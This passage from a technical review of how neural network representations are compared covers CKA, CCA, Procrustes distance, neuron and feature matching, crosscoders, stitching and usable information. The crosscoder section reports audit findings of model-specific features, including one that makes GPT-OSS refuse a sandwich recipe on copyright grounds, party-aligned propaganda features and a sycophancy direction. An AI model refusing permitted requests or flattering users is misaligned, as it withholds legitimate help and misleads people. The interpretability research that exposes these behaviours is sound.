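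CKA also revealed a fault in a convolutional network eight times deeper than the basic design, in which more than half the layers had a high CKA with the last layer. Kornblith and colleagues confirmed the fault by training a classifier on each layer's activations. Accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through the network. The full network was also less accurate than the basic one, at 91.3 per cent against 93.9.

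### What weighting by variance hides

CKA can be rewritten in terms of principal components. Let uᵢ be the pattern of responses across inputs along the i-th component of X, scaled to length 1, and λᵢ the component's variance. Let vⱼ and μⱼ be the same for Y. Then

CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢ μⱼ (uᵢ·vⱼ)² / √(Σᵢ λᵢ² · Σⱼ μⱼ²).

The mean squared canonical correlation is Σᵢⱼ (uᵢ·vⱼ)² divided by the number of directions in the smaller layer. CKA differs only in its weights. It multiplies each (uᵢ·vⱼ)² by the variances of directions i and j in their respective layers. A direction with a tenth of another's standard deviation in both layers therefore gets one ten-thousandth of the weight.

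The stretched four-input layer has two such directions. Deleting its second neuron leaves only the first, which has an activation of 10 for A and B and −10 for C and D. CKA between the layer before and after the deletion is 400/400.02, or above 0.9999. But the accuracy of a linear readout that separates A and C from B and D falls from 100 to 50 per cent, because A and B are now the same point, and so are C and D.

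CCA also fails to detect this deletion, because it compares only as many directions as the smaller layer has. It does detect the change if the second neuron is replaced instead of deleted. Suppose the new neuron is 1 for A and D and −1 for B and C. The canonical correlations between the old and new layers are then 1 and 0, so their mean is 0.5, while CKA is still 0.9999.

Procrustes distance is somewhat more sensitive to small directions than CKA because it sums singular values, while CKA sums their squares. For the deletion, the normalised Procrustes distance is 0.10, while the corresponding distance between the two input-by-input matrices, each scaled to size 1, is 0.01. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) likewise found CKA insensitive to the removal of principal components in trained networks.

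Whether the weighting changes a conclusion depends on the data. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025), a brain-imaging study of how people view scenes, repeated its RSA analysis with CKA. The CKA scores were higher than the RSA scores in one visual region and lower in early visual areas, which the study attributes to CKA's sensitivity to a few dominant components. But across all regions, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.91.

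Distances also depend on how many neurons carry the same signal. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) lists duplicated and redundant features among the factors that can lower linear CKA between networks that are equivalent by its definition of alignment. Suppose the original four-input layer had 100 copies of its first neuron. Each copy adds the same amount to the squared distance between A and C, so the distances are the same as in the tenfold stretch, and CKA with the original is again 0.71. A later layer could treat the copies as a single neuron by giving each a hundredth of the weight.

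### Changing the score without changing behaviour

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, studied a simple change that can lower CKA a great deal. Keep some of the inputs where they are, and move all the others by the same distance in the same direction. As that distance grows, linear CKA between the old and new representations approaches

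ρ/(1 − ρ) · ‖m‖²/E‖x‖² · √d.

ρ is the share of inputs whose activations are not moved, m is the mean of those activations, and E‖x‖² is the average squared length of all the original activations. d is the participation ratio, (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ², which estimates how many dimensions the activations effectively occupy.

The tenfold stretch is an example of this, because moving C and D another 18 units away from A and B and then centring the result gives exactly the stretched layer. With ρ = 1/2, m = (1, 0), an average squared length of 2 and d = 2, the limit is 0.707. The stretched layer already scores 0.714, so moving C and D further would hardly lower the score. The theorem also covers a single outlier, since moving one point away from the rest is the same, after centring, as moving the rest away from it. For one outlier among 10,000 inputs, the first factor is about 0.0001.

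Davari and colleagues tested the effect on the last hidden layer of a CIFAR-10 network, using 10,000 training images. They fitted a linear classifier to the activations and moved one class away from the others without crossing any of the classifier's boundaries. CKA between the original and altered activations fell quickly to 0, yet the same classifier still labelled over 90 per cent of both versions correctly. Moving the activations of a single image could also lower CKA, but only over a much larger distance.

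Those experiments altered stored activations, but in another, Davari and colleagues retrained the network itself. One term in the training objective was meant to keep the network's outputs close to the original ones, and another to push the CKA scores between its layers towards chosen values. Accuracy was 85.9 per cent originally, 85.4 after they raised the similarity of the first and last layers, 85.5 after they raised the similarity of all layers, and 85.4 after they lowered it for all layers. They also made the grid of scores resemble a carrot or a Christmas tree, with accuracies between 85.3 and 85.7. In one of the networks with raised similarity, they found that a group of images from a single class had moved far from everything else, much as in the theorem.

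Networks with similar accuracy can still give different outputs on some images, and finding a change by deliberate search does not show that ordinary training would produce it. Davari and colleagues accept that these changes may never occur in many applications. But something similar does occur without a search. They cite earlier work that traced the large blocks of similar layers in CKA plots of wide and deep networks to a few dominant data points.

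CKA can also be high when networks share little of importance. Davari and colleagues compared a network trained on the true CIFAR-10 labels with one that had memorised random labels and with an untrained one. In both comparisons, the early layers had relatively high CKA scores, but their filters looked very different and their features were not equally useful to linear classifiers.

A possible remedy is to compare only which inputs are near neighbours, so that moving two clusters further apart has little effect. Islam and colleagues built a measure that does this. It stayed high in a test of this kind where ordinary CKA fell. On a benchmark of trained networks, it had the best average rank for vision models, but ordinary CKA was clearly better for language models. The remedy gives up part of the original view because it discards the distances between clusters.

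### CKA and CCA as average agreement between readouts

Harvey and colleagues motivate these scores by asking whether linear readouts fitted to two networks for the same task would produce the same outputs, rather than by starting from geometry. Their derivation takes four steps.

1. Choose a target z, one number for each of the n inputs, and fit readout weights w to the centred activations X by maximising (1/n) zᵀXw − ½ wᵀGw. The first term rewards outputs that follow the target, and the matrix G sets the penalty.
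2. The best weights are w = (1/n) G⁻¹Xᵀz. The readout's outputs are therefore Xw = K_X z, where K_X = (1/n) XG⁻¹Xᵀ.
3. Do the same for the second network. The agreement between the two sets of outputs is their inner product, zᵀK_X K_Y z.
4. Average over random targets whose entries are uncorrelated and have variance 1. The average agreement is tr(K_X K_Y), which becomes a score between 0 and 1 after dividing by ‖K_X‖ ‖K_Y‖.

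If G is a multiple of the identity matrix, the penalty is on the squared weights and the score is linear CKA. If G is the covariance matrix of the activations, the penalty is on the size of the readout's output, and for layers of equal width the score is the mean squared canonical correlation. The two views then differ over what should be penalized in a readout. If large weights are penalized, as might be appropriate for a brain that has to maintain strong synapses, directions in which the activations vary little are hard to use and should count for less. If only the output is penalized, a readout can amplify these directions with no penalty for the large weights required.

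This also explains what happened in the deletion example. If G is the identity and each target has length 1, the agreement between the stretched layer and its one-neuron remainder is 10,000 for the target that separates A and B from C and D. The agreement is 0 for the target that separates A and C from B and D, because the remainder has no information about it. If the second neuron had not been deleted, that agreement would have been 1. The lost readout therefore accounts for one part in 10,001 of the total, even if it were the only one the network used.

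CCA would give the two readouts equal weight, but it is also an average, so completely losing one direction in a layer with 500 lowers the mean squared correlation by only 0.002. Another problem is that the random targets assign unrelated numbers to similar inputs, which few real tasks do. Harvey and colleagues derive a more general formula, tr(K_X K_z K_Y), in which K_z describes how the targets of different inputs are related, and suggest that fixed sets of targets may suit particular comparisons better.

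They also give formulas for the best and worst agreement over all targets of length 1. The worst case cannot serve as a safeguard as it stands, because it is never above 0, even when a network is compared with itself. This is because the columns of X have mean zero, so a readout produces only zeros for a target that is the same for every input. A useful worst case would have to include only targets that at least one of the networks can decode.

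Procrustes distance is not itself an average over readouts, but Harvey and colleagues prove that it constrains one. Let E be the average squared difference between the two readouts' outputs, and P the Procrustes distance between the activations after the adjustment that G implies. If tr K_X = tr K_Y = 1, then

P⁴/R ≤ E ≤ (4P² − P⁴)/R,

where R measures how many directions the difference between K_X and K_Y is spread over. A small Procrustes distance therefore guarantees that readouts agree closely on average, but the converse holds only if R is small. With P = 1, for instance, E lies between 0.5 and 1.5 if R is 2, but between 0.01 and 0.03 if R is 100. Many small differences can thus add up to a large Procrustes distance and barely affect the average readout. This makes Procrustes distance the stricter of the two, though a small value is still a guarantee about averages and not about any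 particular readout.

### What a true metric adds

Researchers who compare hundreds of networks usually want to group them, which requires the scores to behave like distances. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* sets out three conditions for a metric. The distance must be zero exactly when two representations are equivalent under the chosen invariance, it must be the same in both directions, and the distance from X to Z must never exceed the distance from X to Y plus the distance from Y to Z. The last condition is the triangle inequality, which 1 − CKA violates.

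In the four-input layer, suppose one network has only the first neuron, another has only the second, and a third has both. CKA is 0.71 between the two-neuron network and either of the others, but 0 between the one-neuron networks. If 1 − CKA is treated as a distance, each one-neuron network is 0.29 from the two-neuron network, but they are 1 from each other, which is more than the two steps combined. A clustering algorithm could therefore group both one-neuron networks with the third, even though they have a CKA of 0 with each other. Using the angle whose cosine is CKA as the distance removes this inconsistency, because the two steps are then 45 degrees each and the direct distance is 90 degrees, equal to their sum.

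Williams and colleagues show that Procrustes distance is already a metric, and so is its angle version, arccos(s/(‖X‖ ‖Y‖)), where s is again the sum of singular values. They then counted how often older measures violated the triangle inequality. One minus a heavily regularised mean canonical correlation violated it for 17 of 1,128 pairs of mouse brain regions, and for 10,128 of 100,000 sampled pairs of artificial networks, compared at their first layer. RSA with rank correlation violated it for 14 of the 1,128 brain pairs. On the brain data, replacing the regularised CCA score with a true metric changed the family tree of regions, and the two trees were about 85 per cent similar.

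A metric also lets researchers place each network as a point on a map. Williams and colleagues found that about 20 dimensions were enough to keep 95 per cent of the pairwise distances within roughly 5 per cent of their true values for the brain regions, and within roughly 10 per cent for the artificial networks. They could predict a network's test accuracy moderately well from its position on such a map, even when they used only its first layer.

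None of this determines which differences to ignore. The same paper defines metrics that ignore only the order of neurons, metrics that ignore rotation, and metrics that ignore any invertible linear map, and all of them satisfy the triangle inequality.

A newer metric, centred kernel distance, addresses the problem of limited data. It is the distance between the two centred input-by-input matrices, each divided by its number of neurons. Xiong and colleagues prove that no formula applied to a sample of inputs and neurons can estimate CKA or squared Procrustes distance without bias, but that the square of centred kernel distance can be estimated without bias. With M inputs and N₁ and N₂ neurons, the variance of that estimate is at most a constant times D²ε + ε², where D is the true distance and ε = 1/M + 1/N₁ + 1/N₂. For 1,000 inputs and 100 neurons from each system, ε is 0.021. Doubling the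 inputs lowers it only to 0.0205, while doubling the neurons lowers it to 0.011, so recording more neurons would help more. However, the distance is not normalised, so it changes if every activation in one network is doubled, which Kornblith and colleagues wanted a measure to ignore.

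## The view that single neurons or features should be matched

The measures discussed so far quantify how far apart two networks are, but they don't identify what one network represents and the other does not. Matching individual neurons, or the features that several neurons encode together, produces lists of matched and unmatched items that a person can inspect one by one. It can also keep information about the axes, which CCA, CKA and Procrustes distance discard by ignoring rotation. The value of that information depends on whether the axes are meaningful.

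### Why the axes might carry meaning

The main argument for matching single neurons concerns the nonlinear step in each layer. ReLU, a common choice, replaces negative values with zero, one neuron at a time. Khosla and Williams (2023) suggest in *Soft Matching Distance* that such a step may favour some axes over others.

In the four-input example, rotating the layer before a ReLU loses information. Without the rotation, the ReLU maps inputs A to D to (1, 1), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), which are still four different points. With the rotation, it maps them to (0, 1.41), (1.41, 0), (0, 0) and (0, 0), so no later layer can separate C from D. Yet CCA and CKA both give the two versions a score of 1 when they are compared before the ReLU.

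This does not refute the compensating-weights argument, which concerns changes made after the nonlinearity. The axes constrain which activations a layer can produce, but not what the next layer can compute from them. The case for matching single neurons is also weaker for a transformer's residual stream, where no nonlinearity acts directly on single units.

Khosla and Williams illustrate the point with the first layer of AlexNet, an image classifier. Many of the layer's 64 filters detect edges at a particular orientation. After a random rotation, hardly any of the filters look like edge detectors, but a measure that ignores rotation treats the original and rotated filters as equivalent.

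### One-to-one and soft matching

The simplest way to respect the axes is to replace the rotation in Procrustes distance with a reordering:

d(X, Y) = min over P of ‖X − YP‖,

where P is a permutation matrix. There are far too many orders to try them all, but standard assignment algorithms find the best one efficiently. A related score pairs the neurons so as to maximise the average correlation within pairs. For the original and rotated versions of the four-input layer, the best pairing averages 0.71.

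| Measure | Original and rotated | Original and stretched |
|---|---|---|
| Mean CCA | 1 | 1 |
| Linear CKA | 1 | 0.71 |
| Mean correlation after one-to-one matching | 0.71 | 1 |

The last two rows show opposite patterns. A correlation does not depend on the scale of each neuron, so the stretch does not change the matching score. Both the rotation and the stretch affect the matching distance, which is 0.77 after the rotation and 0.67 after the stretch when each layer is scaled to size 1.

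One-to-one matching requires layers of equal width. Soft matching, which Khosla and Williams propose, drops this requirement by treating the problem as one of transport. Each of the Nₓ neurons in X holds 1/Nₓ of a unit of material, and each of the N_y neurons in Y must receive 1/N_y. A plan P specifies how much goes from each neuron i to each neuron j, and the score is

max over P of Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ corr(xᵢ, yⱼ).

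For layers of equal width this is the one-to-one score. The corresponding distance is a true metric.

An older alternative, semi-matching, pairs each neuron in X with its most similar neuron in Y and allows several neurons to share a partner. Wide layers therefore look similar to almost any other layer. The discussion of metrics used three small networks, two with one neuron each and a third with both of those neurons. Semi-matching gives each one-neuron network a score of 1 against the two-neuron network, although the two one-neuron networks have nothing in common. Soft matching gives 0.5, because it must match half of the single neuron to a neuron uncorrelated with it.

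To test whether axes recur across networks, Khosla and Williams gradually rotated one network's activations, from no rotation to a random one, and recomputed the soft-matching score along the way. The score fell steadily in both early and late layers, whereas it should have hardly changed if the axes were arbitrary. It fell whether the two networks differed in their random starting weights, architecture (ResNet20 and VGG16) or training data (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100).

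The result shows only that the axes agree more than chance would predict. In language models, de Varda and colleagues found a slight effect of this kind.

Khosla and Williams also compared four image classifiers with brain scans of four people who had viewed the same 1,000 pictures. Linear regression from network to brain ranked the models in much the same order in each of three visual pathways. With soft matching, the rankings differed between pathways, and convolutional networks ranked above transformers in the ventral pathway, which neuroscientists associate with recognising objects. This fits what many neuroscientists would have expected, but the finding was not checked against any other standard.

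### Neurons without a partner

Soft matching still forces every neuron into some match, which is a poor assumption when most neurons have no counterpart, as in the GPT-2 comparisons. Kapoor, Williams and Khosla (2026), in *Partial Soft-Matching Distance for Neural Representational Comparison with Partial Unit Correspondence*, show that forcing matches can reverse a conclusion. They simulated two candidate networks and a reference network of 100 neurons. Candidate A contained all 100 reference neurons plus 60 of pure noise. Candidate B had 100 neurons, 80 of which matched the reference. Soft matching gave A a score of 0.339 and B a score of 0.415, so it ranked B as more similar to the reference even though B shared fewer neurons with it.

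Their remedy is to transport only a share s of the material. In the simulation, this gave A 0.715 and B 0.645. To choose s, they plot the cost of the best plan against the share left unmatched and take the point where the curve bends most sharply. The resulting measure no longer satisfies the triangle inequality. A high score also describes only the matched neurons, so it means little unless the researcher reports s with it.

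Dravid and colleagues keep only mutual best matches, which they call "Rosetta Neurons", so they don't have to choose a share. The resulting list is cleaner, but a neuron whose role is split between two neurons in the other network can appear in at most one pair.

Kapoor and colleagues compared matched and unmatched neurons in two image classifiers trained from different starting weights. The synthetic images that most strongly activated well-matched neurons were similar across the two networks, while those for unmatched neurons differed. An unmatched neuron could therefore be doing something that the other network does not do, or it could be carrying information that the other network also has but combines differently.

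### From neurons to features

The second possibility follows from the superposition hypothesis, which says that networks represent more features than they have neurons by spreading each feature over several neurons. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (Longon, Klindt and Khosla, 2025) shows how this lowers the correlation between matched neurons. Suppose each neuron in one network encodes a single feature, and each neuron in another mixes n uncorrelated features equally. The highest possible correlation between a neuron in the first and a neuron in the second is 1/√n, which is 0.58 for three features and 0.71 for two, as in the 45-degree rotation. If both networks mix features in pairs, but one groups them as (1, 2), (3, 4) and so on while the other groups them as (2, 3), (4, 5) and so on, matched neurons share one of their two features and correlate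 at 0.5. In all these cases the networks may represent exactly the same features.

The usual tool for separating mixed features is a sparse autoencoder. It is a small network trained to reconstruct activations as a weighted sum of directions from a long list, with only a few directions active for any input. Longon and colleagues tested it on pairs of toy networks that compressed 64 known features into 8, 16 or 32 neurons. Networks of the same size arranged their shared features differently, and almost no neuron had a counterpart with a similar mix (nearly all correlations were below 0.5). Comparing autoencoder features instead of neurons raised the soft-matching score sharply for the networks with 16 and 32 neurons but lowered it for those with 8, perhaps because the two 8-neuron networks had stored largely different features. Scores also rose in the deep layers of image classifiers trained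 on ImageNet.

On this evidence, a low neuron-matching score is ambiguous, since the networks may have different features or mix the same features differently. Comparing features resolves the ambiguity if the autoencoder recovers them correctly. Longon and colleagues prove that perfect recovery is possible if the features are sparse enough, the mixture is well-behaved and the recovery method is exact. Nobody can check the first two conditions directly in a large language model.

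### How a crosscoder works

Researchers who train a separate autoencoder for each network must still pair up the two lists of features. A crosscoder, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2024, learns one list for both networks. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) describes its use for model diffing, which here means comparing a base language model with the chat model that developers made by training it further. The method works as follows for each piece of text x.

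1. Run both models on x and record their activations at the same layer, h_base and h_chat.
2. Feed both into one encoder, which outputs a list of feature activations f₁, f₂, …, none of them negative and most of them zero. The two models share this list.
3. Reconstruct each model's activations with its own decoder. Feature j has one direction in the base model, b_j, and another in the chat model, c_j. The reconstructions are Σ f_j b_j and Σ f_j c_j, plus a constant vector for each model.
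4. Adjust the encoder and both decoders to minimise the squared reconstruction errors of the two models plus a sparsity penalty, λ Σ f_j (‖b_j‖ + ‖c_j‖), where λ sets its strength.

Because each model has its own decoder, the two models need no common coordinates. Rotating one model's activations changes nothing that matters, because the crosscoder can rotate that model's encoder weights and decoder directions in the same way without increasing the error or the penalty. Crosscoders therefore give neurons no special status, but they are still based on the idea that some directions are special, and they use sparsity to find them.

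If only the chat model uses a feature, the base decoder has no need for it, and b_j should shrink to zero. The standard test is therefore the relative norm difference,

Δ = ½ [1 + (‖c_j‖ − ‖b_j‖) / max(‖c_j‖, ‖b_j‖)].

The relative norm difference compares the lengths of a feature's decoder vectors in the base and chat models. It is 0 for a feature found only in the base model, 0.5 when the two vectors are equally long, and 1 for a feature found only in the chat model. Minder and colleagues label features above 0.9 "chat-only".

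A feature shared by two models can also indicate a difference between them, if its direction in one model diverges from its direction in the other. According to a 2025 update in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's series of interpretability articles, such features often respond to single tokens in specific contexts. Comparing directions this way makes sense only when the models have common coordinates, as a base model and a model derived from it roughly do.

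### Shared features that look unique

The base model may have a feature even when the base decoder has a zero for it. Minder and colleagues identified two ways in which the sparsity penalty can produce such a zero.

In the first, "complete shrinkage", the feature is present in both models but weaker in the base model, where the penalty shrinks it to zero. Suppose a feature contributes a vector of length 1 to the chat activations and one of length 0.2 to the base activations. If the crosscoder reconstructs a length r where the true length is a, the loss is (a − r)² + λr, which is smallest at r = a − λ/2, or at 0 if that is negative. With λ = 0.4, the chat vector shrinks to 0.8 and the base vector to 0. Δ is then exactly 1, although the base model has the feature at a fifth of its strength in the chat model. The missing base vector becomes part of the base model's reconstruction error.

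The second artefact, "latent decoupling", arises because the penalty is the same for one shared feature as for two separate copies. For a shared feature with activation f and decoder vectors of length 1, the penalty is f(1 + 1) = 2f. For a base-only copy and a chat-only copy, it is f(1 + 0) + f(0 + 1), which is also 2f, and the reconstructions are identical. Training may therefore produce the two copies, each of which looks unique to one model. Minder and colleagues found such pairs, with decoder vectors pointing in exactly the same direction.

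To detect both problems they developed latent scaling. It finds the multiple β of a feature's chat direction that best explains the base model's activations:

β_base = the value of β that minimises Σₓ ‖β f_j(x) c_j − h_base(x)‖².

Doing the same for the chat model gives β_chat. The ratio ν = β_base/β_chat should be near 0 for a feature specific to the chat model and near 1 for one equally present in both. In the shrinkage example, β_base is 0.25 and β_chat is 1.25, so ν is correctly 0.2. To tell the two artefacts apart, the researcher computes the ratio twice more, replacing the activations first with the crosscoder's reconstruction errors and then with its reconstructions. A high ratio for the errors indicates shrinkage, and a high ratio for the reconstructions indicates decoupling.

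Minder and colleagues applied the test to the middle layer of Google's small model Gemma 2 2B and of its chat version. The standard crosscoder labelled 3,176 features chat-only. Most failed the test, which required an error ratio below 0.2 and a reconstruction ratio below 0.5. Many had reconstruction ratios as high as those of features labelled as shared.

Minder and colleagues then replaced the penalty on the size of every contribution with BatchTopK, which keeps only the largest contributions in each batch of text, k per input on average, and sets the others to zero. This removes the pressure to shrink a small base vector, and two copies of a feature now use up two places where one would do. With about 100 active features per token in both crosscoders, the new one had fewer features labelled chat-only, but most of them passed. In a comparison of equal numbers of features from each crosscoder,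 using the 3,176 with the highest Δ from the new one, more of the new crosscoder's features were specific to the chat model at every threshold.

Minder and colleagues also tested whether these features affect behaviour. They took the base model's activations, added the chat-direction contributions of a chosen set of features, and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. Over 512 conversations, they measured the KL divergence between this output and the real chat model's. For the first nine tokens they scored, the half of the BatchTopK features with the highest Δ closed 50 per cent of the gap, and the half with the lowest closed 6 per cent. In the standard crosscoder, ranking by Δ was useless, but ranking by latent scaling worked almost as well as the BatchTopK crosscoder did, so the standard crosscoder's features included real differences between the models as well as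 false ones.

Some of the surviving features are easy to interpret and respond to harmful requests, false statements by the user or questions about the model's own experiences. About 40 per cent of the chat-only features fire mainly on the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. Replacing the base activations with chat activations at those markers alone closed at least as much of the gap as using the better half of the features did, which suggests that much of what chat training adds is concentrated there.

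### Models with different architectures

Comparing a model with a later version of itself is easier than comparing two different models. The Transformer Circuits Thread also describes stage-wise diffing, which tracks how a dictionary of features changes over successive rounds of training. This method separates the effect of new data from the effect of a changed model more clearly than a crosscoder does, but it works only on two versions of one model. Crosscoders don't have this restriction, and *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) was the first paper to use them on models with different architectures.

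Their concern, opposite to that of Minder and colleagues, was that training may miss features unique to one model. A feature that helps to reconstruct both models reduces the error twice, so training favours shared features. Their "dedicated feature crosscoder" divides the list of features in advance into A-only, B-only and shared features. It reconstructs model A from the A-only and shared features, and model B from the B-only and shared features. An A-only feature has a decoder vector of exactly zero in B.

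One test used artificial activations with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of them unique to one model or the other. This version recovered more of the unique concepts than a standard crosscoder, especially when its list was too short to hold every concept. It also produced more false positives, some of which were shared concepts placed in a reserved group. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept the extra false positives because, in a safety audit, missing a dangerous feature is worse than checking a harmless one.

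Since the zero is now built in, it is no longer evidence that the other model lacks the feature. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore scored exclusivity separately. They trained a linear map from A's activations to B's and used it to translate the feature's direction. They then steered both models by adding to each model's activations its version of the direction while it wrote its answers. A language model, Claude Opus 4.1, rated how similar the effects were from 1 to 5, and the exclusivity score is 6 minus that rating. A top score means that the best linear translation they could find did not preserve the effect, so the linear maps of the CCA view serve here as a test of uniqueness. A poor translation would also raise the score, which they treat as a proxy.

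They compared two pairs of open models, using 100 million matched pairs of activations from the middle layers, and reserved 5 per cent of the features for each model.

| Model | Feature | Effect of adding it | Effect of subtracting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B (compared with Llama) | Alignment with the Chinese Communist Party | Propaganda-like answers | More truthful answers about Tiananmen Square |
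| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (compared with Qwen) | American exceptionalism | Assertions of American superiority | Nothing interpretable |
| GPT-OSS-20B (compared with DeepSeek) | Refusal on copyright grounds | Refuses a sandwich recipe as copyrighted | Attempts the text it would have refused, mostly inventing it |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B (compared with GPT-OSS) | Alignment with the Chinese Communist Party | Propaganda-like answers | Less censorship |

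All four features received the top exclusivity score. For the Qwen and Llama features, Claude also rated answers to 30 prompts at a range of steering strengths. Each feature had a strong effect in its own model and almost none in the other. The DeepSeek result is a weaker replication than it looks because that model is built on a Qwen3 model.

Jiralerspong and Bricken also tested the shared features. They took a direction that makes Llama sycophantic, which they had found without the crosscoder, and expressed it as a weighted average of shared features. Applying the same weights to Qwen's decoder vectors for those features gave a direction that made Qwen sycophantic in a very similar way.

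It is less clear how much a method like this can discover unaided. The two researchers explain in their paper that earlier work had led them to expect the political features, although their post for Anthropic, *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026), presents the party-alignment feature as the kind of "unknown unknown" that ordinary testing misses. The copyright feature is the better example, since they hadn't known about that difference beforehand. They found it by filtering the candidates for potentially worrying descriptions and then steering. Most of the features in the reserved groups did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour.

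The results also vary between training runs. The party-alignment feature appeared in all five runs and the American exceptionalism feature in four, but narrower features, such as one about the status of Taiwan, appeared in only two or three. A feature's absence from one run is therefore only weak evidence that the models do not differ in that respect.

Even when a feature is truly exclusive to one model, the other model may represent the same information without a corresponding direction. As Jiralerspong and Bricken point out, Llama may well represent the Chinese Communist Party's positions. But it has no single direction that is linearly related to Qwen's and has the same effect on its answers.

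### Vision models and their example images

In vision research, the usual way to show what a feature means is to display the images that activate it most. *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* uses this approach to compare networks. Its method, RSVC, breaks one network's activations for a class of images into ten "concepts", each with a strength for every image patch, and then fits a linear regression that predicts those strengths from the other network's activations. If the regression predicts a concept badly, the second network lacks that concept, at least in linear form.

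One test of RSVC used two networks with a planted difference. The first was trained on bird photographs in which a pink square usually accompanied a single species, the common eider. The second was trained with the square on images of every species, so the square did not help to identify any of them. Both networks classified about 34 per cent of the test images correctly. RSVC found a concept in the first network that responded to the square. Predictions of this concept from the second network's activations had a correlation of about zero with its actual values, while other concepts still matched well.

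RSVC also checks whether a mismatch affects the output, by replacing the true strengths of one concept with the predicted ones and passing the result to the classifier. Worse predictions changed the output more for important concepts, but even a bad prediction made no difference for unimportant ones.

The same group later found, in *Representational Difference Explanations* (Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona, 2025), that such methods can miss differences between very similar networks. They compared an early and a late version of a network that classified handwritten 3s, 5s and 8s, with accuracies of 94 and 98 per cent. A standard decomposition produced nearly the same example images for both. The two versions differed on ambiguous digits, but the images that activate a concept most are the easy ones.

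Their alternative, RDX, doesn't use a list of features. For each image, it ranks all the others by distance in each network. It then looks for groups of images that are close neighbours in one network but not in the other, giving most weight to pairs that at least one network places close together. For the digits, it found styles of 3, 5 and 8 that the early version confused. In another test, Kondapaneni and colleagues removed "spotted wing" from a bird classifier's 112 concepts, and RDX returned groups in which the altered model mixed spotted and plain wings.

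RDX outscored the decompositions in every comparison, but the score measured how often the displayed images were closer together in one network than in the other, which is almost exactly what RDX selects for. Kondapaneni and colleagues caution against relying on this score alone. They also found that only some of the differences RDX revealed between two networks' representations of maple trees corresponded to differences in classification.

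### What a list of features leaves out

RDX does not need reconstruction because it works directly on distances. Crosscoders and RSVC compare only what their features reconstruct, and the remainder can be large. Jiralerspong and Bricken's crosscoders explained 81.7 per cent of the variance in the activations, leaving 18.3 per cent that no feature describes. That share is a poor measure of the remainder's importance, because squared error, like CKA, is biased towards high-variance directions.

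Minder and colleagues measured how much behaviour the remainder contains. They combined the crosscoder's reconstruction of the chat model with the base model's reconstruction error and ran the result through the rest of the chat model. This closed 59 per cent of the gap in outputs over full responses and 78 per cent over the first nine tokens. They also tried the reverse, combining the base reconstruction with the chat model's error. The error closed slightly more of the gap than the features did over full responses, but much less over the first few tokens, so the features capture how a chat model begins an answer better than how it continues. A further problem for RSVC is that the size of the reconstruction error varies from network to network, which may affect the similarity scores.

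Sparsity also determines which features appear on the list. In the original four-input layer, one property separates A and B from C and D, and another separates A and C from B and D. Describing each input by these two properties takes two active features, with a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. Four features pointing to the corners of the square reconstruct the layer just as well with one active feature per input and a penalty of 1.41. A sparse dictionary with room for four features would therefore list one for each input and none for either property, even though a linear readout recovers both properties perfectly. Sets of example images have a similar limitation. Kondapaneni and colleagues note that RDX would split a graded property such as roundness into several groups.

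A crosscoder also cannot show a change in when a feature is active, because both models share one list of activations. If chat training made an existing feature respond to new kinds of text, the crosscoder might represent this as a new chat-only feature, and Minder and colleagues say they cannot tell the two cases apart. This is a serious gap in a method for studying further training, because much of the earlier research they cite describes such training as adapting existing capabilities more than creating new ones.

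## The view that only what the network can use should count

Many of the differences that feature lists and example images reveal have no effect on a network's outputs. One response is to count a difference between two representations only if later computation can use it.

Deleting the second neuron of the original four-input layer does no harm if the rest of the network only has to separate A and B from C and D, but it makes separating A and C from B and D impossible. In both cases CCA gives a score of 1 and CKA a score of 0.71, because neither measure depends on what the later layers do. The most direct way to take those layers into account is to run them.

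### How stitching works

Stitching tests whether one network (the receiver) can do its job with activations from another (the sender). It works as follows.

1. Train both networks and freeze all their weights.
2. Keep the sender's layers up to a chosen point and the receiver's layers after a chosen point.
3. Join the two halves with a new layer, the stitch. This is usually an affine map, the same one at every position in an image or for every token in a text.
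4. Train the stitch and nothing else.
5. Divide the accuracy of the combined network by the receiver's own accuracy. A ratio near 1 counts as evidence of similarity.

Researchers keep the stitch simple so that the stitched network's performance depends on what the sender has computed rather than on extra computation in the stitch. If the receiver's next layer begins by taking weighted sums, an affine stitch only changes the weights in those sums and adds no depth.

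*Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) distinguishes two ways to train the stitch. Task-loss matching adjusts it until the combined network gives the correct labels, or the labels the receiver would give. Direct matching ignores the output and uses ordinary least squares to make the translated activations as close as possible to the receiver's own.

Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, trace stitching to Lenc and Vedaldi, who used it in 2015 to study whether two networks' representations were equivalent. In 2021 Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak stitched together networks trained on the same task in different ways, and lost little accuracy. They took this as support for the "Anna Karenina" hypothesis, that all successful networks learn roughly the same internal representations. *Model Stitching*, a 2022 workshop paper,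 reported that stitches could reach high accuracy even from a late layer of one network into a much earlier layer of another, which is harder to explain.

### Usable information

Stitching scores depend on what the stitch and the receiver can compute. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, by Almudévar and Ortega, builds this dependence into the definition of information.

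Let V be a family of predictors, such as all linear classifiers. Let H_V(Y | Z) be the lowest average loss that any member of V can achieve when it predicts a label Y from a representation Z, where the loss is −log of the probability given to the correct label. Let H_V(Y | ∅) be the lowest loss without any input. The usable information is the difference:

I_V(Z → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | Z).

If V contains every possible predictor, this is ordinary mutual information. Suppose the four inputs A to D are equally common and we measure loss in bits. Without seeing the input, the best a predictor can do on an even split is to give each side a probability of one half, for a loss of 1 bit. A linear classifier that separates A and B from C and D can bring the loss as close to 0 as we like, so that property has 1 bit of linearly usable information. For the property that groups A with D and B with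 C, the best linear classifier still gives every input a probability of one half, so the linearly usable information is 0. If V includes networks with a hidden layer, the usable information for this property is 1 bit.

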